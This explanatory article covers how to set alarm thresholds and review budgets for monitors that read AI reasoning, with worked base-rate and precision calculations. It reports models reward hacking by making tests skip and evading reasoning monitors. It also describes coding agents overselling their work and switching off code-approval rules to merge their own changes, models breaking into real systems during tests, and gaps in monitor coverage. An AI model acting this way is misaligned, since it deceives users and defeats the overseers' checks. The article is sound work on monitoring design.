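# Alarm thresholds and review budgets for monitoring AI reasoning in different deployments

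## What a reasoning monitor does and what its threshold controls

A reasoning monitor is an automated system that reads the reasoning an AI model writes out while it works, usually together with the model's actions, and checks for signs of misconduct. Most monitors are themselves AI models, though some are much smaller classifiers. The monitor gives each piece of work a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An alarm typically sends the work to a person for review. Lowering the threshold catches more misconduct but also raises more alarms, so reviewers spend more of their time on work that turns out to be harmless. AI developers have to choose thresholds for several settings, since they monitor models in training, agents that write code and do research inside the company, and some of the systems they sell to customers.

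### Why developers read a model's reasoning

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Users could get earlier chat models to write one by asking them to "think step by step", but developers train reasoning models to do so by default. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect the chain of thought to be informative. Training does not penalise the model for what its reasoning contains, so it creates little pressure to keep anything out. Training also favours reasoning that leads to a high score, so the text tends to contain the steps on which the answer depends. If the model earns its score by cheating, those steps may well include the plan to cheat.

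This monitoring grew out of work on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025), researchers gave a reasoning model partly finished code and told it to make all the unit tests pass (unit tests are small automatic checks that code behaves as it should). They used a simple prompt to have GPT-4o, a chat model, monitor the model's reasoning and actions while it trained. The reasoning was often blunt, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and in one case it set out how to make the testing software skip every test. During the run, the model found two hacks that worked in nearly all its training environments. After staff noticed each one, they patched the bugs that allowed it.

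The researchers also tried a monitor that saw only the model's actions, meaning its code edits and commands, and it was far less effective. This is partly because a person cannot realistically check 10,000 lines of code by a better programmer, and a planted bug may look like any other line, whereas a sentence announcing the plan is short and easy to recognise. But training can easily destroy the advantage of reading the model's reasoning. When the researchers cut the model's reward each time its reasoning triggered the monitor, the model cheated somewhat less, but the monitor could detect almost none of the cheating that remained. OpenAI advised developers against training hard on the reasoning they want to monitor.

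Four months later, 41 researchers, many of them from competing laboratories, urged developers to invest in reading chains of thought alongside other safety methods (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025). They warned that the method misses some misconduct and may stop working if developers change how they build models. By October 2026, OpenAI was using the method routinely. A reviewer model reads an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception, unauthorised actions or attempts to manipulate evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026).

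A chain of thought is an incomplete record of what a model computes, and models sometimes leave out things that influenced them. Guan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that a monitor only needs enough information to accurately predict a particular property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it will do harm. They call the ability to make such predictions from the text monitorability. They compared monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions and final answers, or everything. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better than those that saw only the actions and final answers, and monitors that saw everything generally did best.

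How long this will last is uncertain. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning at the scale of late 2025 did not materially reduce monitorability. But the OpenAI researchers behind *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. They tracked two proxies for monitorability, which they call imperfect: how capable a model is without written reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes there. Better base models need the written reasoning less, and reinforcement learning can increase the control. GPT-6.2 Astra, a released model, shows signs of this trend. OpenAI's safety report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), rates it as better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

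### From a trajectory to an alarm

A monitor scores a trajectory, which is the full record of one task or conversation, including the model's reasoning, its calls to outside tools and its outputs. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) breaks a monitor down into the part of the record it receives, when it scores, and the function that computes the score. In the simplest design, the operator writes a prompt that describes the misconduct, pastes in the trajectory and asks a model for a rating. Pramod and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10 and, for most of their monitors, averaged five ratings because a model may rate the same text differently each time. If the monitor scores a long task after every step, the highest score determines whether the trajectory raises an alarm.

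These scores mainly rank trajectories by how suspicious they are. Nothing in the procedure makes a score of 80 out of 100 mean an 80% chance of misconduct, and another model given the same prompt might use the scale quite differently. Operators therefore can't choose a sensible threshold from the scale alone and have to calibrate it. In *Back to Basics*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) ran their monitors, which score from 0 to 100, on 620 trajectories that they knew to be harmless, and set each threshold so that about 5% of them, or 31, would raise an alarm. They limited false alarms because human time is "limited and valuable".

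Coarse scores make this harder. If a monitor gives only whole-number scores, many harmless trajectories may sit exactly at the threshold, and moving it by one point adds or removes them all together. *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (2026) breaks such ties at random, raising alarms on just enough of the tied cases to hit the intended rate. This doesn't fix a monitor that gives the maximum score too freely, because a random choice can't separate the harmless trajectories with that score from the bad ones. One design that Pramod and colleagues tried gave the maximum score to about a quarter of harmless trajectories in one of their test sets. Any threshold low enough to raise alarms would have flagged at least that quarter.

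### Counting the errors

Suppose a monitor reads 10,100 trajectories, of which 100 are bad by the operator's definition. With these invented figures, the outcomes at one particular threshold are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad trajectories | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless trajectories | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| All trajectories | 180 | 9,920 | 10,100 |

The catch rate, *t*, is the share of bad trajectories that raise an alarm, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless trajectories that raise a false alarm, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models as monitors by their miss and false-positive rates, and found that models with a lower rate of one error tended to have a higher rate of the other.

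Precision is the share of alarms that are real, which here is 80 out of 180, or 44%. People easily confuse it with the false-positive rate, *f*, which is the share of sound trajectories that raise an alarm. In the table, *f* is 1%, but 56% of alarms are false. An operator can measure *f* using only sound trajectories. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) did this with its monitor for faulty reasoning, which raised alarms on two of 193 sound chains of reasoning (1.04%). Precision also depends on how rare bad trajectories are and how many of them the monitor catches.

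Moving the threshold changes all these figures. If the operator lowers it until 500 of the 10,000 harmless trajectories raise an alarm, the monitor might catch 89 of the bad ones. That is nine more than before, but with 400 more false alarms, and precision drops to 15%. If the operator instead raises the threshold until only 10 harmless trajectories raise an alarm, the monitor might catch 60 bad trajectories and miss 40, with a precision of 86%.

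A monitor's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows its catch rate at each false-positive rate. Setting the threshold selects a point on this curve but doesn't change the curve, which depends on how well the monitor's scores separate bad trajectories from harmless ones. Improving the curve requires a better monitor or better evidence. For instance, Ben-Levi and colleagues added automatically generated hints about suspicious steps to the records their monitors read. For five of the six models they tested, this gave the highest catch rate at a false-positive rate of 5%.

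The distinction between the curve and the threshold helps in interpreting a result that seems to contradict the case for reading chains of thought. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra acted as a monitor and missed 19% of the records in which another OpenAI model had committed a violation. When it also received the full chain of thought, it missed 51%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Perhaps the reasoning contained plausible excuses and the monitor accepted them. The institute also pointed to the risk that models from one family share blind spots. But the miss rate alone doesn't show whether the monitor had become worse at distinguishing violations from acceptable behaviour or only less likely to flag anything. In the second case, false alarms would have fallen too, and a lower threshold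 might have made up for the extra misses. OpenAI's technical report gives neither the number of records in the comparison nor an explanation for the drop in detection, so the result is a reason to test what a monitor should read but weak grounds for withholding the reasoning in every deployment.

### The audit budget

An audit budget is the number or share of trajectories that people can examine in a given period. The term is common in AI control, which is research on how to safely get useful work from a model that may be trying to get around its safeguards. Researchers in this field ask how much bad behaviour people would catch if they could examine only a fixed share of the model's work. Greenblatt and colleagues, whose work started the field, set the audit budget at 2% of trajectories in the setup that Pramod and colleagues cite.

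The operator wants the highest catch rate *t* possible while *f* stays at or below some limit. A limit on *f* covers only false alarms, whereas a review budget covers every alarm, including real ones. In the table of counts, *f* is 1%, but 1.8% of all trajectories raise an alarm because misconduct is fairly common there. If only one trajectory in 100,000 were bad, the two percentages would differ by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Pramod and colleagues prefer the limit on *f* because an operator can set it from harmless traffic alone, without knowing how much misconduct there is.

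Fixing a budget also changes what counts as a good monitor. A popular summary of a ROC curve is the area under it, which is 1 for a monitor that ranks every bad trajectory above every harmless one and 0.5 for one that guesses. The area weights false-positive rates of 40% or 70% as heavily as small ones, although hardly any review team could work at such high rates. A monitor can therefore have an excellent area and still do poorly at the low rates a team can handle. This is why all three 2026 calibration papers above report catch rates at a stated limit: 10% for Pramod and colleagues, 5% for Ben-Levi and colleagues, and 1%, 2% and 5% in *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors*.

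### One monitor, two deployments

A worked example makes it easier to see what these limits mean in practice. Its figures are all invented. The monitor is the one from the table of counts, and it has these five points on its ROC curve:

| False-positive rate *f* | Catch rate *t* | Miss rate | False alarms per 100,000 harmless trajectories |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 89% | 11% | 5,000 |
| 1% | 80% | 20% | 1,000 |
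| 0.1% | 60% | 40% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 36% | 64% | 10 |
| 0.001% | 17.5% | 82.5% | 1 |

Each tenfold cut in the false alarm rate, starting from 1%, lowers the catch rate by 18 to 24 percentage points. At the strictest setting, the monitor misses more than 80% of bad trajectories.

A company uses this monitor in two places. INTERNAL is a group of AI research agents working inside the company, with access to its code and computers. CONSUMER is a public chat product, where each conversation counts as one trajectory.

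| | INTERNAL | CONSUMER |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trajectories per week | 20,000 | 50,000,000 |
| Base rate *p* (share that are bad) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Bad trajectories per week | 20 | 500 |
| Reviews per week | 250 | 2,000 |
| Reviews as a share of all trajectories | 1.25% | 0.004% |

The example assumes that the monitor has the same ROC curve in both deployments, so any difference between the two must come from the deployments and not from the quality of the monitor. This assumption may not hold in practice, because research agents and members of the public produce very different text.

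INTERNAL's reviewers have enough time to read each week's 20 bad trajectories twelve times, and CONSUMER's have enough to read their 500 four times, but neither team knows which trajectories are bad. The monitor is meant to find them. No single threshold can serve both deployments, although the company would find it simplest to calibrate the monitor once and use the same threshold everywhere.

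## How the rarity of bad reasoning decides what an alarm is worth

The example company's monitor catches 80% of bad trajectories in both deployments at a false-positive rate of 1%. But about 7% of alarms from INTERNAL are real misconduct, compared with less than 0.1% of alarms from CONSUMER. This difference comes entirely from the base rate, *p*, the share of trajectories that are bad.

### Calculating precision

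Suppose the monitor reads *N* trajectories. Of these, *pN* are bad, and the monitor raises an alarm on a share *t* of them, which makes *ptN* real alarms. The other (1 − *p*)*N* are harmless, and it raises an alarm on a share *f* of those, which makes (1 − *p*)*fN* false alarms. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

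This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given misconduct (*t*) into the probability of misconduct given an alarm.

In a week at INTERNAL, the monitor raises alarms on 16 of the 20 bad trajectories and about 200 of the 19,980 harmless ones, so its precision is 7.4% (16 of 216). At CONSUMER, it raises alarms on 400 of the 500 bad trajectories and about 500,000 of the nearly 50 million harmless ones, so its precision is 0.08%. CONSUMER's reviewers would have to open about 1,250 alarms for each bad trajectory they find, compared with 13 or 14 at INTERNAL.

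The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a trajectory is bad, once it has raised an alarm, are the odds beforehand multiplied by *t*/*f*. At this threshold *t*/*f* is 80, so an alarm is equally strong evidence in both deployments. But at INTERNAL it raises odds of 1 to 999 to about 1 to 12, and at CONSUMER it raises odds of 1 to 99,999 to about 1 to 1,250. For half of all alarms to be real, *t*/*f* must be about 1/*p*, which is 1,000 at INTERNAL and 100,000 at CONSUMER. The invented ROC curve gives these results:

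| False-positive rate *f* | *t*/*f* | Precision at INTERNAL | Precision at CONSUMER |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 18 | 1.8% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 80 | 7.4% | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 600 | 38% | 0.6% |
| 0.01% | 3,600 | 78% | 3.5% |
| 0.001% | 17,500 | 95% | 15% |

INTERNAL passes 50% precision somewhere between the third and fourth rows, while CONSUMER doesn't reach it even at the strictest setting. The right threshold depends on precision, but also on how many alarms people can review and how much harm a miss would do.

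When misconduct is this rare, a better catch rate raises precision only slightly. If the monitor caught every bad trajectory at a false-positive rate of 1%, CONSUMER's precision would rise from 0.08% to 0.1%. If it kept its 80% catch rate and cut false alarms to a tenth, precision would rise to 0.8%.

### The same problem in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers met this problem decades ago with intrusion detection systems, which read a computer's activity logs and raise an alarm at signs of a break-in. Stefan Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that these systems' false alarm rate limits their usefulness more than their detection rate does. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson's first example is a medical test that is right for 99% of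 sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

Axelsson then imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. That makes the base rate 2 in 100,000, twice CONSUMER's. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises false alarms on one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are real. With a more realistic catch rate of 70%, 58% are real. But if the false alarm rate is one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with a perfect catch rate.

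The argument also applies to trajectories that raise no alarm. Axelsson calculated that when a detector raises no alarm, there is almost always no intrusion, whatever the detector's catch rate. Intrusions are so rare that this would be nearly as true without a detector. At CONSUMER, a trajectory has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being bad before the monitor reads it, and about a 1 in 495,000 chance if it then raises no alarm. The monitor still misses 100 bad trajectories each week.

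Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would write more log data and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly. It would also get worse for a chat product if harmless use grew faster than misuse. Axelsson had to assume the number of intrusions because real figures were hard to get. Operators of AI monitors now have some measurements, although these vary enormously.

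### How often coding agents misbehave

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), by the research organisation Transluce, measures two kinds of misconduct in about 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, each corresponding to one trajectory. More than half of the sessions came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of open-source developers' work with coding agents, and the rest from Transluce's own use of such agents.

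One kind of misconduct was overselling, in which the agent describes its work to the user more favorably than its own evidence supports. The other was monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens a check on its work without permission. "Monitor" here includes software tests, automatic checks on new code and reviews by people.

An AI judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, used a detailed rubric to decide whether each session showed the behaviour, whether that was a close call, and whether the case was severe. A severe case had to be flagrant or have serious consequences. In one severe case of evasion, an agent switched off the rule that another party must approve changes to the main code, merged its own work, and switched the rule back on. In a milder case, an agent skipped the automatic checks on a change that a person would still review before it took effect.

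Another Claude model expanded a short description of each behaviour into a rubric, which Transluce staff then rewrote. They tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions and read cases that the judge had marked severe. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then checked each severe case by writing the best argument that the behaviour was absent before deciding whether to overturn the verdict. Staff reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

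| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own use |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monitor evasion, any | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, any | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The judge can make mistakes too, so the base-rate argument also applies to it. The share of sessions it flags, *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*, includes false positives. If it wrongly marked 1% of harmless sessions as severe, about half of the 1.9% would be errors. The problem is probably smaller than this, because the judge marked at most about 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions as severe for either behaviour. Its false-positive rate on those sessions can't be much higher than 0.1%, but it could be higher on SWE-chat, where some sessions contain long lists of rules that an agent might break or a judge might misread.

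Other limits lower the figures. The judge marked a case as severe only when the session itself contained strong evidence, and Transluce found it hard to catch agents that mislead by leaving something out. Many sessions also had no check for an agent to evade, so the rate among sessions with a check must be higher.

The cases are also spread unevenly. One developer's sessions account for 41 of the severe evasion cases, perhaps because those sessions had explicit rules about code review. Counting those 41 as harmless would cut the SWE-chat rate from 1.9% to about 1.1%. The rate might be much higher than average at a company whose agents work under similar rules, and almost zero at one with few rules.

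### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Anthropic then ran a much larger search for something far rarer, reviewing 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. The models had been instructed to attack fictional targets and told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

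That review missed a set of transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January, among them. In September, Anthropic reported that it had since widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale.

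The four incidents comprise seven bad runs, because one incident consisted of four separate runs that attacked the same company. Precision is calculated over runs, since the monitor scores each one separately and each can raise its own alarm. Someone counting organisations to notify would count incidents instead. The difference is small here, but a fault that recurs across thousands of runs could count as one incident.

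In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports that during a month-long review in spring 2026 it flagged over 10% of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could cheat to obtain. A training environment is a task set-up that a model may attempt many times, and the model might cheat in all, some or none of those attempts. The figure is therefore the share of set-ups that Anthropic flagged and can't be read as the rate of cheating per attempt.

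The choice of denominator matters even more. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The first review found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, a rate almost 3,000 times higher. The larger pool has a lower rate because the first scan found no sign of internet access in about 98% of its transcripts. An operator deciding how to monitor cybersecurity tests would learn more from the smaller pool, though even that rate comes from exercises in which the models were told to attack something.

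### Why there is no single base rate

How often models misbehave depends on what counts as misbehaviour. In SWE-chat, overselling of any kind is about 19 times as common as severe overselling. Anthropic found a similar spread in its training data. Using classifiers, it found mild "biased reasoning", in which a model recognises a constraint and argues its way around it, in roughly 2–4% of training episodes for several models. For one of these models, Claude Mythos 5, only about 0.025% of episodes contained reckless, dishonest or destructive acts that the model excused because its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic advises caution about absolute rates from a single classifier.

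Rates also vary by setting. With the same judge and rubric, monitor evasion was 21 times as common in SWE-chat as in Transluce's own sessions. The next table shows the precision of the example's hypothetical monitor at some of these measured rates, assuming it still catches 80% of bad trajectories at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| What counts as bad | Where | Measured share | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
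| Any overselling | SWE-chat | 34.7% | 98% |
| Any overselling | Transluce's own use | 5.7% | 83% |
| Severe monitor evasion | SWE-chat | 1.9% | 61% |
| Severe overselling | Transluce's own use | 0.1% | 7% |
| Harmful acts excused as simulated | Mythos 5 training | 0.025% | 2% |
| Break-ins to real systems | Anthropic's wider search | 1 in 69 million | 1 in 860,000 |

Almost every alarm from a monitor for exaggerated claims of success could therefore be correct, while almost all alarms from an equally accurate monitor for break-ins would be false. If an operator counts both behaviours as "bad", the combined precision will look high, but almost all the correct alarms will be for exaggerated claims, the milder behaviour.

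Deliberate safety tests distort the rate further. Developers often set up situations that tempt a model to misbehave, which makes misconduct far more common, and these trajectories may be mixed with ordinary work in the same internal traffic. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and Anthropic notes that an automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, models with real internet access and their usual safeguards removed attacked real targets in 10 of 122 runs, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

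Suppose INTERNAL's traffic for one week includes 100 extra trajectories from such tests, all of them bad. The monitor flags 80 of these, 16 of the 20 ordinary bad trajectories, and about 200 harmless ones. Precision seems to rise from 7% to 32%, although the monitor hasn't caught any more misconduct in ordinary work. If reviewers dismiss the 80 test alarms as false, precision seems to fall to about 5%. Labelling test trajectories in advance avoids both errors.

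rud.is describes one such review at Anthropic, where a safeguard against biological weapons misuse had been switched off for eleven months for outside contractors who give feedback on its models. Staff later ran a classifier over the stored transcripts and separated out the flagged ones that came from deliberate tests. They found no concerning misuse in the other 62.

### What it means to find nothing

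A search that finds no bad trajectories limits how high the base rate can plausibly be, though it doesn't show that the rate is zero. If each trajectory has an independent chance *p* of being bad, the chance of finding none in *n* is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance is about 5% when *np* is 3, and lower when *np* is higher. So after *n* trajectories with no bad ones, an operator can say with 95% confidence that *p* is at most about 3/*n*.

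Transluce reports severe evasion in 0.0% of its own 3,671 sessions, which could mean no cases or one, since two would round to 0.1%. The true rate could still be as high as 0.08%, or about one in 1,200, if there were no cases, and about 0.13% if there was one. Either way, it could be 80 times CONSUMER's rate.

To show that its base rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, INTERNAL would need to review 3,000 randomly chosen trajectories and find no bad ones, which would take 12 weeks of its reviewers' time. CONSUMER would need to review 300,000 to show that its rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000, which would take its reviewers nearly three years even if they did nothing else.

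Here *n* counts only the trajectories that a person or monitor has examined. rud.is lists one class of Anthropic's internal traffic from which the company's monitor read a sample of 0.2%. At that rate, the monitor would read 2,000 of a million trajectories, and finding nothing in them would only bound the rate of bad reasoning at about one in 670. Cases that cluster, like the 41 from one developer or the four runs against one company, also weaken the bound, because a random sample can easily miss the whole cluster.

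If the examination catches only a share *t* of bad trajectories, the limit rises to 3/(*nt*). Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence of a high catch rate, but four is a small sample. The exact bound for a sample this small is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), so the result is consistent with a search that misses up to 53% of incidents. The first review had missed one of the four.

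### When the base rate is wrong by a factor of ten

Given how widely the measured rates vary, an operator could easily be wrong about *p* by a factor of ten. These are the consequences for the two invented deployments at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| | *p* ten times lower | *p* as assumed | *p* ten times higher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| INTERNAL: real alarms per week | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| INTERNAL: all alarms per week | 202 | 216 | 358 |
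| INTERNAL: precision | 0.8% | 7.4% | 45% |
| CONSUMER: real alarms per week | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |
| CONSUMER: all alarms per week | 500,040 | 500,395 | 503,950 |
| CONSUMER: precision | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.8% |

Precision is almost proportional to *p* as long as most alarms are false. INTERNAL's precision rises only sixfold in the last column because real alarms make up a large share of the total there.

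The number of alarms is a poor guide to which column an operator is in. INTERNAL's staff would probably notice a rise from 216 alarms a week to 358. But at CONSUMER, ten times as much misconduct would increase the number of alarms by only 0.7%, as would a rise in the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.007%.

The operator learns much more by reading a random sample of the alarms than a random sample of all traffic. Bad trajectories are about 80 times as common among CONSUMER's alarms as in its traffic overall, so 3,750 alarms that all turned out to be false would support the same limit on *p* as 300,000 random trajectories with no bad ones. Reviewers could read the 3,750 alarms in about two weeks. But this method works only if the operator knows *t* and *f*. If the monitor catches 8% of bad trajectories instead of the assumed 80%, the true limit on *p* is ten times higher.

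## Turning review capacity into a limit on false alarms

An operator that is unsure of the base rate of misconduct can still estimate how many trajectories its reviewers can read each week. That number limits how many alarms the monitor can usefully raise. When misconduct is rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the limit on alarms is in effect a limit on the false-positive rate.

### The budget constraint

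Suppose a deployment produces *N* trajectories in a period and people can review *B* of them. The alarms fit the budget if

*N*(*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*) ≤ *B*

The expression in brackets is the share of all trajectories that raise an alarm. Solving for *f* gives

*f* ≤ (*B*/*N* − *pt*) / (1 − *p*)

If *p* is small and real alarms take up little of the budget, this is close to *f* ≤ *B*/*N*. The operator then needs only *B* and *N*, which are easy to count. The approximation fails when bad trajectories are common. In SWE-chat, where about 35% of sessions contained some overselling, a monitor with an 80% catch rate would flag 28% of all sessions even with no false alarms.

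For INTERNAL, *B*/*N* is 1.25% and the exact limit on *f* is about 1.17%. For CONSUMER, *B*/*N* is 0.004% and the exact limit is about 0.0037%. The next table sets *f* a little below the limit for each deployment. The catch rate in the CONSUMER column falls between two rows of the invented ROC curve. That curve follows a reported pattern in which logit(*t*) is roughly linear in logit(*f*), where logit(*x*) is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)).

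| | INTERNAL | CONSUMER |
|---|---:|---:|
| False-positive rate *f* | 1% | 0.003% |
| Catch rate *t* | 80% | 25% |
| False alarms per week | 200 | 1,500 |
| Real alarms per week | 16 | 126 |
| All alarms per week | 216 | 1,626 |
| Reviews available per week | 250 | 2,000 |
| Bad trajectories missed per week | 4 of 20 | 374 of 500 |

CONSUMER has eight times as many reviewer hours as INTERNAL but 2,500 times as much traffic, so it misses three-quarters of its bad trajectories. Its precision, at about 8%, is nearly the same as INTERNAL's, so someone who looked only at the reviewers' results would see little difference between the two.

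If the two deployments swapped thresholds, CONSUMER would catch far fewer bad trajectories. At a false-positive rate of 1%, reviewers who opened 2,000 of its 500,000 weekly alarms at random would find one or two bad trajectories instead of 126. They would do much better by opening the highest-scoring alarms first, but that amounts to raising the threshold. INTERNAL, at a false-positive rate of 0.003%, would get about six alarms a week and catch five bad trajectories, leaving almost all of its review capacity unused.

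Adding reviewers would raise CONSUMER's catch rate only slowly. It would need about 19,600 reviews a week, nearly ten times its budget, to catch half of its bad trajectories, and about 500,000 to match INTERNAL's 80%. With 50 reviews a week instead of 250, INTERNAL could still catch 13 of its 20 bad trajectories.

Real scans can also flag more transcripts than reviewers can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first scan in the company's search for break-ins flagged 9.2 million transcripts. CONSUMER's reviewers would need 88 years to read them.

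Published test results are hard to apply at false-alarm rates as low as CONSUMER's. The 10% limit that Pramod and colleagues use would give INTERNAL 2,000 false alarms a week, eight times its budget. The strictest limit in *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* is 1%, which fits INTERNAL's budget but is 250 times too high for CONSUMER. An operator in CONSUMER's position would have to extrapolate far beyond these tests or measure its own monitor at much lower rates.

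### Leaving some slack

Lowering INTERNAL's threshold until the expected number of alarms equals the budget of 250 a week would catch about one more bad trajectory every five weeks. But the number of alarms varies, so it would exceed the budget in nearly half of all weeks. With 216 expected alarms, chance variation alone would push the number over budget in about one week in a hundred, if alarms are independent. They often aren't, since one new tool or unusual project can set off dozens at once. Reviewers may also miss more real cases as false alarms accumulate, which is another reason to stay below the limit.

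The budget also has to let reviewers respond in time. INTERNAL's 216 alarms come to about 31 a day, and its 250 reviews come to 50 per working day. If nobody works at the weekend, reviewers start on Monday with about 62 alarms waiting and don't clear the backlog until Thursday. That delay may be acceptable for studying how agents behave, but it is far too long for stopping an agent that is copying passwords. OpenAI faces a similar problem. According to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI (2026), outside the training of OpenAI's most advanced models, its monitoring system alerts people only during working hours, and those alerts are switched off for internal use of its coding agent, Codex.

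### Setting the threshold from harmless traffic

Once the operator has a limit on *f*, it can calibrate the monitor by scoring harmless trajectories and setting the threshold at the (1 − *f*) quantile, the score that a share *f* of them exceed. If INTERNAL had 5,000 harmless trajectories, it would set the threshold just below the 50th-highest score. If CONSUMER had 100,000, only three would be above the threshold, so one or two unusual trajectories could change the threshold a lot.

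The harmless trajectories must resemble the deployment's own traffic. A score of 70 might be rare in ordinary chat but routine among agents that test software for security holes. *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* used monitors that look for backdoors in programs. It set a separate threshold for each set of programs, based on the honest programs in that set.

A quantile threshold sets the false-positive rate on the sample, but it doesn't ensure a useful catch rate. The same paper left Claude Haiku 4.5 out of its table of catch rates because many of the model's replies were lost and it scored many honest programs near the top of the scale. At false-positive limits of 1% and 2%, the model flagged few of the backdoors.

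When misconduct is very rare, the operator can skip the labelling and take the quantile from all traffic. CONSUMER could use last week's 2,000th-highest score as this week's threshold. This is simple and keeps the workload steady, but resetting the threshold every week can hide a rise in misconduct.

Suppose INTERNAL always flags the top 1.25% of its traffic, and its base rate rises tenfold, to 200 bad trajectories a week. The monitor still raises exactly 250 alarms, but its threshold has moved up, its false-positive rate has dropped to about 0.5%, and it catches about 150 of the 200. With a threshold fixed from harmless traffic, alarms would have risen from 216 to 358, which would have exceeded the review budget but alerted the company to the change. An operator that prefers the steady workload can get the same warning by tracking the threshold or the share of alarms that reviewers confirm.

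### Why the highest likelihood ratios come first

So far the operator has flagged the highest scores. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933, justifies this approach. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a piece of evidence appears in bad trajectories than in harmless ones. According to the lemma, for any limit on the false-positive rate, no rule that uses the same evidence can catch more bad trajectories than the rule that flags the highest likelihood ratios first and stops at the limit.

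The proof works by swapping flagged groups of trajectories for unflagged ones. Suppose a rule flags a group containing 0.1% of harmless trajectories and 0.2% of bad ones, a ratio of 2, but ignores another containing 0.1% of the harmless trajectories and 2% of the bad ones, a ratio of 20. Flagging the second group instead of the first leaves *f* unchanged and raises the catch rate by 1.8 percentage points. Any rule that flags a group with a lower ratio while ignoring one with a higher ratio can be improved this way, until no such swap remains.

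The example's ROC curve shows how quickly the ratio drops. Each row below covers the trajectories between two thresholds, starting with the highest scores. The last two columns show how many alarms in that band reviewers would read for each bad trajectory found.

| Harmless trajectories, ranked by score | Share of bad trajectories in the band | Likelihood ratio | INTERNAL: reviews per bad trajectory | CONSUMER: reviews per bad trajectory |
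|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top 0.001% | 17.5% | 17,500 | 1.1 | 7 |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 18.5% | 2,060 | 1.5 | 50 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 24% | 270 | 5 | 380 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 20% | 22 | 46 | 4,500 |
| 1% to 5% | 9% | 2.3 | 450 | 44,000 |
| The other 95% | 11% | 0.12 | 8,600 | 860,000 |

A monitor's score has to rise with the likelihood ratio, though it doesn't have to equal it. It may not rise if, for example, the monitor gives its highest scores to any trajectory that mentions passwords, in a company whose agents manage passwords all day. Reviewers can test for this by recording how many alarms they confirm in each band of scores. If they confirm more alarms between 80 and 90 than above 90, they should read the alarms in the lower band first and fix the monitor.

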